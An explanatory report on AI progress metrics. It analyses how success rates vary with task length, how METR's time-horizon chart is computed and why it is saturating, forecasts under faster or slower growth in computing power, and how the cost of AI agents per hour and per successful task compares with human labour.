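Across all models, old and new, the relation between length and success is

log-odds of success = 1.09 − 0.31 × log₁₀(minutes a person needs)

This gives a success rate of 69% for a ten-minute task, 63% for an hour, 56% for ten hours and 48% for a hundred, so the rate falls by only about 20 points when a task is 600 times as long. The standard of quality matters more than the length. On a task of median length, just under three hours, 60% of answers were usable, 49% were of at least average quality and 26% were superior.

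The researchers suggest that the curve may be flat because many long office tasks aren't chains of steps in which any mistake ruins the result. A weak paragraph in one part of a market report, for example, doesn't make the next part wrong. If tasks were such chains, success should fall quickly as they got longer.

The method may also explain part of the flatness. Raters estimated how long each task would take, usually after they had seen the answers, and random errors in those estimates make any real effect of length look weaker. It is also doubtful whether 700 words can represent a week's work. Still, the Center for AI Safety also found no fall in success with length on the Remote Labor Index, where freelancers reported how long they had actually worked. Both results suggest that the steep curve is specific to some kinds of work, such as programming.

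Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task on which models reach a given success rate doubles every 3.8 months. This figure can make progress sound faster than it is. Success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, so a small rise in success greatly increases the task length at which models succeed half the time. The researchers therefore prefer to report the change in the success rate itself, which the first version of the study put at 8–11 percentage points a year, depending on task length.

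Workers would see such a change coming. A translator or claims handler would notice AI getting steadily better at most of the job over several years, rather than going from useless to excellent at one part of it in a few months. The researchers add that even this kind of steady, broad improvement can be very disruptive if it happens fast.

### Two lines through two points

Mertens and colleagues expect near-perfect success rates to take years longer to reach than rates of 80–95%, mainly because they assume that the log-odds of success rise at a steady rate. The following calculation illustrates the effect of this assumption and is not a forecast. It uses only the 50% and 65% success rates from the first version of the study, each dated to the middle of its quarter.

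A straight line through the two points rises by 12 percentage points a year. In log-odds, 50% is 0 and 65% is 0.62, so a straight line on that scale rises by about 0.5 a year.

| End of year | Straight line | Straight line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 70% | 69% |
| 2026 | 82% | 79% |
| 2027 | 94% | 86% |
| 2028 | over 100% | 91% |
| 2029 | over 100% | 94% |

The straight line reaches 100% in mid-2028. The log-odds line reaches 99% around 2033 and 99.9% around 2038. On the log-odds line, a year of progress adds 12 percentage points at 50%, less than 4 at 90% and 0.4 at 99%.

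The firm in the $100 example, which stops checking at 96.7%, would drop review in spring 2028 if the straight line is right and in early 2031 if the log-odds line is right. The extra three years of review would cost it $30 a task, and the success rates observed so far can't show which line is right. Halfway between the two points, at the start of 2025, the straight line gives 57.5% and the log-odds line 57.7%. To detect that difference, researchers would need about 300,000 ratings of models from that date, even if both end points were exactly right.

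The lines are three points apart by the end of 2026, but the end points aren't exact, and an error of two points in each matters more than the choice between the lines. If the true rates were 48% and 67%, the log-odds line would give 83% at the end of 2026 and reach 99% in late 2031. If they were 52% and 63%, it would give 74% and reach 99% in late 2036.

Other curves fit equally well. Between the two points the failure rate fell from 50% to 35%, or by 30% in 15 months. If it kept falling by 30% every 15 months, success would reach 90% at the end of 2029, but 99% only around 2038, five years later than on the log-odds line. Mertens and colleagues tried one alternative curve and got similar forecasts, but their alternative also approaches 100%. Neither curve allows for a group of tasks that models can't do at all, for example because the necessary information isn't written down anywhere.

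The researchers call their forecast an upper bound. Developers have already multiplied the computing power behind leading models many times, and further increases may cost too much. Algorithms may be improving more slowly, and chips are approaching physical limits. These are good reasons to expect a slowdown at some point, but there is no sign of one yet in the other tests. The odds of success grow about 1.6-fold a year on the log-odds line, whereas they grew 27-fold in 13 months on the Remote Labor Index.

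The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the index started near zero and its agents received bigger budgets and better tools over time. But the tide study includes no models newer than August 2025, and each model gave a single short answer. An agent that can open files, test its work and try again may be much more reliable than the same model answering once. The forecast for 2029 could therefore be too low, even if the general shape of the curve is right.

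### Effects outside the tests

The economic effects were still hard to see when models reached parity. In February 2026 Epoch AI called them muted and took this as a sign that GDPval does not work well as an early indicator of automation.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks US jobs with data from the payroll company ADP. Since the launch of ChatGPT, employment has fallen among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Older workers and less exposed occupations show no such decline, so total employment has changed little. Higher interest rates and remote work don't explain the pattern.

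Freelance work should react sooner, because clients buy it one project at a time and can switch to AI without dismissing anyone. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, reports that demand is shifting between kinds of work, and that projects involving AI have larger budgets and more hours. Both companies benefit commercially from the view that AI creates work for freelancers. The results are compatible with clients doing simple jobs themselves with AI and hiring people for larger ones.

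The overall effect may be small because firms adopt new technology slowly. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread, because companies had to change their procedures and regulators had to change their rules. The dates support this explanation. The system that completes 41% of freelance projects appeared in November 2026, and a year earlier the best one completed 2.5%, so economic statistics for most of 2026 describe firms that were using much weaker models.

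Even quick adoption could be hard to detect. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI cuts the cost of some office tasks by 30%, that these tasks make up a fifth of all work, and that a third of firms use AI for them. The total saving is 2%. Spread over four years, it adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which normal variation from year to year could easily hide.

Another possible explanation is that the tests are unrepresentative. If gathering context, talking to colleagues and putting the result to use take up most of the working day, a model can match professionals on self-contained test tasks and still save little time overall. Mertens and colleagues caution that their own success rates may be similarly unrepresentative. They gave the models all the information each task required, which a firm may find expensive or legally difficult to do, and they probably got more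 responses from occupations that are easy to survey and perhaps easier to automate.

Low reliability may also hold firms back. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests agents on 122 long professional tasks. The leading model averages 77.4% but fully passes only 45.9% of the tasks, and someone still has to find the errors in a partly correct report. Reliability can't be the whole explanation, though, because at GDPval's parity scores, AI with full expert review already costs about half as much as the expert alone. If real tasks were like the test tasks, firms that adopted AI should be saving a lot of money even if experts reviewed all of its work.

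The explanations lead to different forecasts. If adoption is the obstacle, savings will keep growing for years even if models stop improving. If the tests are unrepresentative, GDPval scores could rise to 90% with little effect on costs. If reliability is the obstacle, savings on each task should grow slowly until firms can stop checking the AI's work, then rise quickly. Because this would happen at a different time for each task, economy-wide data would smooth out these jumps, and researchers would have to track the cost of individual tasks within firms to see them.

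## The METR time-horizon chart: a trend that outgrew its measure

AI success falls much faster with task length on software tasks than on office tasks, and METR uses that decline to measure AI progress. Its best-known chart plots each model's time horizon against its release date. The time horizon is based on how long a task takes a human expert, not how long the AI works on it. On a logarithmic scale, the points have risen along a nearly straight line since 2019, and forecasters extend the line to estimate when AI will be able to do a month's or a year's work alone.

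METR wanted a scale that would outlast individual tests. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models were mastering new tests so quickly that nobody could draw a long trend through the scores. METR put easy and hard tests on one scale by measuring how long they take humans. But by 2026, it was running out of tasks long enough to test the best models.

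### How METR computes a horizon

The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR pays people to do a task as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need 2, 3 and 4.5 hours, the task counts as three hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task several times with the same instructions, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results:

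log-odds of success = *β* × ln(*h*/*t*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, and METR chooses *h* and *β* separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the log-odds are zero and the success rate is 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

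A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's December 2025 figures for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These imply a *β* of about 0.58. The firm in the $100 example stops checking at a success rate of 96.7%. On the same curve, the model would reach that rate only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

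A model may consistently succeed on some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and consistently fail on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm whose work resembled the tasks in the first group could have automated it long before the average success rate looked good enough.

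METR's human standard is a skilled professional with about five years' relevant experience who is new to the project, like a new hire or freelance contractor. Someone who already knows the code would usually be faster, so a two-hour horizon covers less than two hours of that person's work.

### From seven months to under four

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the main steps: 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

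In early 2026 METR replaced its set of 170 tasks with a new one of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1, and more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. Both sets show growth speeding up, but they disagree on how much:

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
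| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures since 2019 agree partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. On the new tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. The models had not changed, and METR attributed the difference to a slightly different mix of tasks.

The larger set soon became too easy as well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called for much longer tasks. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

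In November, METR published results that extended the chart with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

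### What saturation does to a forecast

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks the model usually passes and tasks it usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 failed too few tasks for a precise estimate. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR staff member, the model solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. METR's 95% confidence interval for the model's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. No task in the set was longer than 30 hours, so the top of that range is an extrapolation to more than twice the length of any task the model attempted.

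The interval spans 3.7 doublings, or 13 months of progress at a doubling every 3.6 months. A forecaster who wanted to know when AI could do a task that takes a person a working year of 2,000 hours would have got these dates:

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | September 2028 | early 2031 |
| 12 hours | spring 2028 | mid-2030 |
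| 66 hours | summer 2027 | late 2028 |

Even with a perfect measurement, a forecast would depend on which trend the forecaster chose. A working year is seven doublings from a horizon of exactly 16 hours, the longest METR considered measurable. Those doublings take 25 months at the faster pace and 49 months at the slower one.

With so few long tasks, small decisions in the analysis also change the result. In a research note from March 2026, METR tested several of them on Opus 4.6:

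- **Easy tasks.** When METR counted every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks force the fitted curve to be shallow, and a shallow curve crosses 50% further out. A model can therefore get a longer horizon by making careless mistakes.
- **Public tasks.** Without the 15% of tasks that anyone can look up, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of this came from a handful of machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.
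- **The shape of the curve.** Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.
- **Task lengths.** Correcting for errors in the human times might lower the 50% horizon by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

These measurement errors are large, but they affect forecasts only modestly. At the current pace, a 35% cut in the time horizon delays every forecast date by about two months. The choice of tasks matters far more, and METR considers it the main source of uncertainty.

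Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, correctly objects that the chart looks saturated only because METR asks for 50% success, and that the same tasks would leave plenty of room at 80% or 95%. But an 80% chart would also saturate soon. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours. At the November pace, two more doublings would bring it to 16 hours about seven months later. A 99% horizon would instead require many very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

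### Why longer tasks are hard to add

METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and estimated the rest. About 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours could take 4. Estimates for the longest listed tasks are also the most likely to be too high, because an overestimate can itself place a task among the longest.

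Timing people properly soon becomes expensive as tasks get longer. Suppose experts cost $100 an hour, METR wants three successful times per task, and half of the attempts succeed, as happened on its longer tasks in 2025. Timing a task that takes a working month would cost about $100,000, and timing 30 of them would cost $3 million. A single year-long task would cost $1.2 million, and by the time the experts finished it, the AI horizon would have grown tenfold at the November pace.

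Longer tasks would not solve everything, because an hour of human work isn't a fixed unit of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that this holds over most of the range, but that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

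Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. Their result matters more for predicting its future growth, because we can't tell from METR's older tasks whether there is another range of task lengths, between a week and a year, where difficulty barely increases. If there is, a small improvement in models could make the horizon jump past that range. If difficulty instead rises more steeply there, for example because year-long projects depend on decisions that nobody can check for months, the horizon could stall while models keep improving.

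### Can the horizon become infinite?

Suppose an AI system could do everything a human expert can, however long the task. Its success rate would never fall below the expert's, so its time horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity. If AI is going to match people at every task length by some date, the argument goes, its horizon must grow faster than exponentially before then, with each doubling taking less time than the last.

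If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months, the horizon would become infinite after 36 months. It would grow from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour year in about 16 months, instead of 20 if every doubling took 3.6 months.

METR's formula shows how this could happen without any sudden jump in ability. Suppose a model always succeeds on 98.2% of one-minute tasks, and successive versions get steadily better at keeping long tasks on track, so that *β* falls in equal steps:

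| Slope (*β*) | Success on an eight-hour task | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 57% | 13 hours |
| 0.5 | 71% | 50 hours |
| 0.4 | 82% | 370 hours |
| 0.3 | 90% | 5 working years |
| 0.2 | 94% | 4,000 working years |

The time horizon grows rapidly, while the success rate on day-long tasks improves by less with each step. A firm would notice only the change in the success rate, and at 94% the firm in the $100 example would still check every result.

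There are two reasons to doubt forecasts based on this argument. It gives no date for the speed-up, since growth could stay exponential until well past year-long tasks. It also assumes that people have no limit on the length of task they can complete, but METR's professionals failed about half of their attempts at the longer tasks, so a system that only matched those attempts would have a finite horizon. The argument is stronger if systems are compared with a well-chosen expert who has as much time as the task needs.

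The data offer little support so far. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. The slopes don't clearly show the flattening in the table either. METR found in a research note that a single slope shared by all models predicted unseen results better than a separate slope for each, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this. The separate slopes may be too noisy to reveal a real change.

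A different argument for accelerating growth is that AI is starting to speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that progress on Anthropic's internal index of ability had been about twice as fast over the previous year as in the year before that. METR judged that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

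Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this would mean. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from computing power as well as better methods, so doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast, the square of that figure. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. If better models speed up researchers further, growth could compound very quickly.

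It will compound only if AI's help grows faster than the remaining ideas become harder to find. AI's contribution so far is also disputed. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

### What if computing power grows more slowly?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model a break in the other direction. In their model, the horizon depends on the computing power used to train a model, multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also take computing power. As ideas get harder to find, methods can keep improving at a steady rate only if the computing power for experiments keeps growing. Both sources of progress therefore depend on the same input:

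future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past computing growth) × future computing growth

In the model, if computing power doubles half as often, so does the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in computing power but share the same methods. The horizon rose with computing power roughly as predicted, though it levelled off somewhat at the top. They don't consider this decisive, especially because they inferred most of the horizons from other tests.

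They then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, in which computing power grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under those projections, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% arrives seven years later than it would on the simple trend. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon is shorter today, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown.

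Those dates assume the old seven-month trend. At the November pace, the 50% horizon would reach a month in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown starts, but the slowdown would still delay longer tasks and higher success rates. Suppose the 50% horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and the 80% horizon was 4 hours, and that the growth rate halves in January 2028. The 50% horizon would reach a working year about 6 months late, in early 2029, and the 80% horizon would reach it 18 months late, in early 2031. A shortage of computing power would therefore delay a firm that needs reliable work much more than you would expect from the usual chart.

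The model assumes that computing power, not labour, limits research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a runaway in which AI improves its own software without more hardware. If Cotra is right that AI already makes researchers about ten times as productive, and that labour matters about as much as experiments, AI labour could partly offset a slowdown in computing growth. But if experiments are the bottleneck, faster researchers will mostly wait for results.

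### Checkable tasks and judgement

The strongest doubts about the chart concern the kind of work it covers. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. A program has to be able to score every task, which excludes most open-ended work. The tasks involve no other people or agents, and they rarely include limits on resources or penalties for mistakes. Witkin also objects that the human completion times come from a small and biased group of people close to METR.

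METR concedes much of this. It says that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, that agents do worse on messier ones, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. It also says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's eight-hour day. These limits make the chart a weaker forecast of AI's effect on jobs, but the horizon still grew from minutes to days on the same kind of task.

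Training methods may explain why progress is uneven. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It works badly where success is vaguely defined or takes months to appear, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. *How to game the METR plot* points out that AI companies also train directly on cybersecurity and machine-learning problems like METR's, though it doesn't accuse them of targeting the chart. This training could make models improve faster on METR's tasks than on other work.

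The November update tested work that requires more judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied the limits of AI tests, welcomed the new tasks and said the results did not surprise him.

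The difference in cost is probably even larger than the difference in ability. If a program can check the result of a $100 task for $1, a $3 AI attempt breaks even if it succeeds 4% of the time. If an expert has to check the result for $60, the attempt must succeed 63% of the time. AI is therefore improving fastest on the tasks where it can save money with the least reliability.

### The chart and real work at AI companies

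OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often AI agents complete real tasks for their own researchers. From these figures, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Forecasters who extend METR's chart using a broader index of AI ability get 80% horizons 33 and 41 times as long. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, overestimated the task length by a factor of more than 100.

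Part of the gap was predictable. Experts who know a project can be up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors, so a task that takes a contractor two hours might count as 12 minutes of work at OpenAI. That leaves a factor of three or four, which messier tasks could explain. A fixed gap would also matter less than it seems, since with exponential growth at the November pace, even a 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of about 18 months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

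Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggest why. From March to October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A METR-style curve fitted to each month's two success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from 13 minutes to 16.

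This calculation is rough because it extends a curve well beyond the two task lengths that define it. Researchers may also have given agents harder tasks as the agents improved. But it shows how both sides could be right. Agents got much better at long tasks they had usually failed, while the tasks OpenAI could hand over with few failures barely got longer.

The kind of work mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. The last figure doesn't fit a simple division between work a computer can check and work that relies on judgement, because a computer can check much of that code.

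### How earlier extrapolations fared

Forecasts that extended the original trend were too low. METR puts the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at about one hour. If the best model's horizon had doubled every seven months from there, it would have reached 3.3 hours in February 2026 and 6.6 hours by September. METR instead estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with even the low end of the interval above the forecast, and later about a working week for GPT-6 Astra. METR's original report had also mentioned a possible doubling time of three to five months since 2024, based on only six models. Doubling every four months gives 8 hours and 27 hours for the same dates, which is much closer to METR's estimates.

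People who followed the field closely made the same mistake. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by a METR employee, reports that a forecast for the end of 2026 was out of date by February. It says it was no longer plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks by December. An extrapolation in Lee's April 2026 article predicted that models would reach week-long tasks in 2027, but they did so in autumn 2026.

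A related measure rose even faster. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that this horizon would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra was probably already at 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026. The researchers can't narrow this range because the model solves nearly all of their tasks.

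The most aggressive forecast, the *AI 2027* scenario, instead overestimated progress. On Naam's reading, it predicted that by late 2026 AI would complete tasks that take people months. METR's update estimates that the best models can complete tasks that take people about a week, and only with 50% success. So far the horizon has grown faster than the seven-month trend but more slowly than this faster-than-exponential scenario.

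Forecasters can't yet say whether growth has started to slow. In early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used so much of developers' computing budgets that they could no longer expand it quickly. The November doubling time of 3.6 months is equivalent to tenfold growth a year, the same pace that essay estimated. It is about a fifth slower than the 89-day doubling time METR had reported for models since 2024. But METR changed its tasks between the two estimates, and its previous change of tasks had shifted the doubling time for the same period by about as much.

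## What an agent's hour of work costs

METR's chart shows how long a task AI can handle, but not what the attempt costs. METR wants the best result each model can achieve, so it lets agents keep working until extra computing power stops helping. If AI can handle longer tasks partly because far more is spent on each one, a forecaster could correctly predict when AI will be able to do a month's work and still be wrong about when that work will be worth paying for.

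Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, published in December 2025, was the first careful analysis of what an AI agent's hour of work costs. Over seven years, AI models had become about 4,000 times larger and generated about 100,000 times as many tokens (the word fragments that AI companies bill for) per task. Developers had also made models much more efficient, so it wasn't obvious whether AI was getting cheaper or more expensive compared with people.

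### Sweet spots and plateaus

Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of running it on a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. The horizon is measured in the hours a person would need to do the task. An agent that costs $20 to run on a two-hour task therefore costs $10 an hour, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

To estimate hourly costs, Ord used a METR chart that plots time horizons against spending per task. The human line is nearly straight, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. At best, a human software engineer costs $120 an hour. The AI curves rise steeply at first and then flatten out, and Ord marks two points on each of them:

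- **The sweet spot** is where the hourly cost is lowest. Below it, a 10% rise in spending lengthens the horizon by more than 10%. Above it, the gain is less than 10%.
- **The saturation point** is where a 10% rise in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord admits that this cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

The same model can be cheap or expensive, depending on how far a user pushes it:

| | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
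|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its sweet spot | $13 at the start of its plateau |
| GPT-5 | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 at its sweet spot | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |

GPT-5 therefore cost about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one. The cost rose about 25 times, while the task length rose less than three times. Because the agent fails half the time at its horizon, a successful two-hour task would cost about $480, twice what the engineer would cost.

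Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and expected practical use of agents to fall further and further behind METR's trend.

Ord was cautious about the data. The prices for OpenAI's models seemed to be estimates based on an older model, o1, and he thought they might be several times too high. Some curves jumped at the end because the model did not submit its answer until its budget had almost run out. The chart also covered only a few models, and he did not plot hourly cost against release date, which would have tested his claim directly.

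METR's staff had a more favourable impression of costs. David Rein, a METR researcher, said in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP, recorded in September 2025, that METR gave recent models about 8 million tokens per task. On longer tasks, he said, using a model was at least ten times cheaper than paying a qualified person. Rein still expected very long tasks to become expensive, and wanted to measure success and cost together. METR later introduced such a metric, which The Decoder describes as the budget above which a person is cheaper than an agent.

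### Longer tasks or more expensive hours

The cost per task can rise simply because the tasks are getting longer. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from a rise in AI's cost as a share of the human cost. If an agent does a two-hour task for $6 and its successor does an eight-hour task for $24, the cost per task has quadrupled, but both agents cost $3 an hour, or 2.5% of the engineer's price. Developers could repeat that many times without making AI uncompetitive. If the successor instead cost $240 for the eight-hour task, the share would have risen to 25%, and two more tenfold increases would take it far above the human price.

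Redwood Research suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, with exceptions such as the AI systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its charts use invented data, so they illustrate the question but aren't evidence either way. A reader suggested testing this by comparing how quickly the cost per task doubles with how quickly the horizon does.

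Ord's method may also overstate hourly costs because it divides a budget by a horizon, and agents often spend less than their budget. Suppose an agent typically finishes two-hour tasks for $4 but needs $40 for some eight-hour ones. Raising the budget from $4 to $40 adds a few successes on long tasks, which might lengthen the 50% horizon from 2 hours to 2.5. Dividing $40 by 2.5 gives $16 an hour, although typical two-hour tasks still cost $2 an hour. This problem and the doubtful OpenAI prices both make AI look more expensive, so Ord's highest figures are probably too high. The shape of the curves may still be right, with the last improvements in a model's horizon costing far more than the first.

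### The price after launch

Every model in Ord's analysis was among the best available when it came out. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to a related essay by Ord, points out that this omits how the price of a given ability changes afterwards. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token was more expensive, but the total cost fell to about a third in eight months.

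Costs fall partly because developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, teach models to reason more briefly, and run them on better chips. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given ability was falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At the faster rate, an agent that could rebuild a complex economics web page for $50,000 would do it for $500 two years later.

A larger study in September 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), found an even faster decline. The lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

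The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year. Two years later, it is falling by 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge extra for a new ability, until competitors catch up.

The rate also depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier analysis in which the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2 on another. Newer models continue the decline in cost outside Epoch AI's five tests. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 performs about as well as Fable 5.1 on many tasks and costs less than the earlier Opus 5.

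Ord's finding is compatible with falling prices because Ord tracks the hardest task AI can do, which changes every few months, while Epoch AI tracks the same task over time. Assuming the o3 figure of $350 an hour is accurate, if the price of that performance then fell 13-fold a year, it would drop below the engineer's $120 in about five months. At 4.7-fold a year, it would take about eight months.

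The delay can still grow. Suppose new models already cost as much per hour as people, and the hourly cost at the frontier triples every year. Each year's hardest tasks would start at three times the hourly cost of the previous year's and take five months longer to become affordable. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the affordable horizon would double about every 5.1 months. Ord would be right that practical use was falling behind the chart, but practical use would still advance very quickly.

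These calculations assume that long agent tasks get cheaper as quickly as exam questions, which is uncertain. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be less robust, and may do better on tests than in real work. Roodman and Bye also call test scores an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. Nils Lehr, a reader of their article, asked how much of the price decline comes from AI companies selling at a loss. Companies that do so could later raise their prices.

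### When the agent has to try again

A low price per attempt is little help if almost every attempt fails. The simplest way to model this is to assume that an agent has the same chance of going wrong in every hour of a task. Its success rate then falls with task length in the way a radioactive material decays. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* the length of the task,

success rate = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

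A task as long as the horizon succeeds half the time, one twice as long a quarter of the time, and one three times as long an eighth of the time. If the firm keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, it needs 2^(*t*/*h*) attempts on average. With a cost of *c* for each hour of task length,

cost per success = *c* × *t* × 2^(*t*/*h*)

Suppose the agent has a horizon of 16 hours and costs $5 an hour, a person costs $120 an hour, and the firm can recognise failures for free:

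| Task length | Success rate | Agent's cost per success | Person's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | $5 | $120 |
| 16 hours | 50% | $160 | $1,920 |
| 40 hours | 18% | $1,130 | $4,800 |
| 73 hours | 4% | $8,600 | $8,760 |
| 120 hours | 0.6% | $109,000 | $14,400 |

The agent is cheaper than a person for tasks up to about 73 hours long. At that length it succeeds once in 24 attempts on average, and each attempt costs a twenty-fourth of what the person would charge, so the two cost the same. Each extra 16 hours doubles the number of attempts needed, so on longer tasks the agent soon costs far more than the person.

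If the agent's price fell tenfold to 50 cents an hour, the break-even length would rise only to about 127 hours. Doubling the horizon at the old price would raise it to 147 hours. In this model, a modest gain in reliability is therefore worth more than a large price cut, at least for long tasks.

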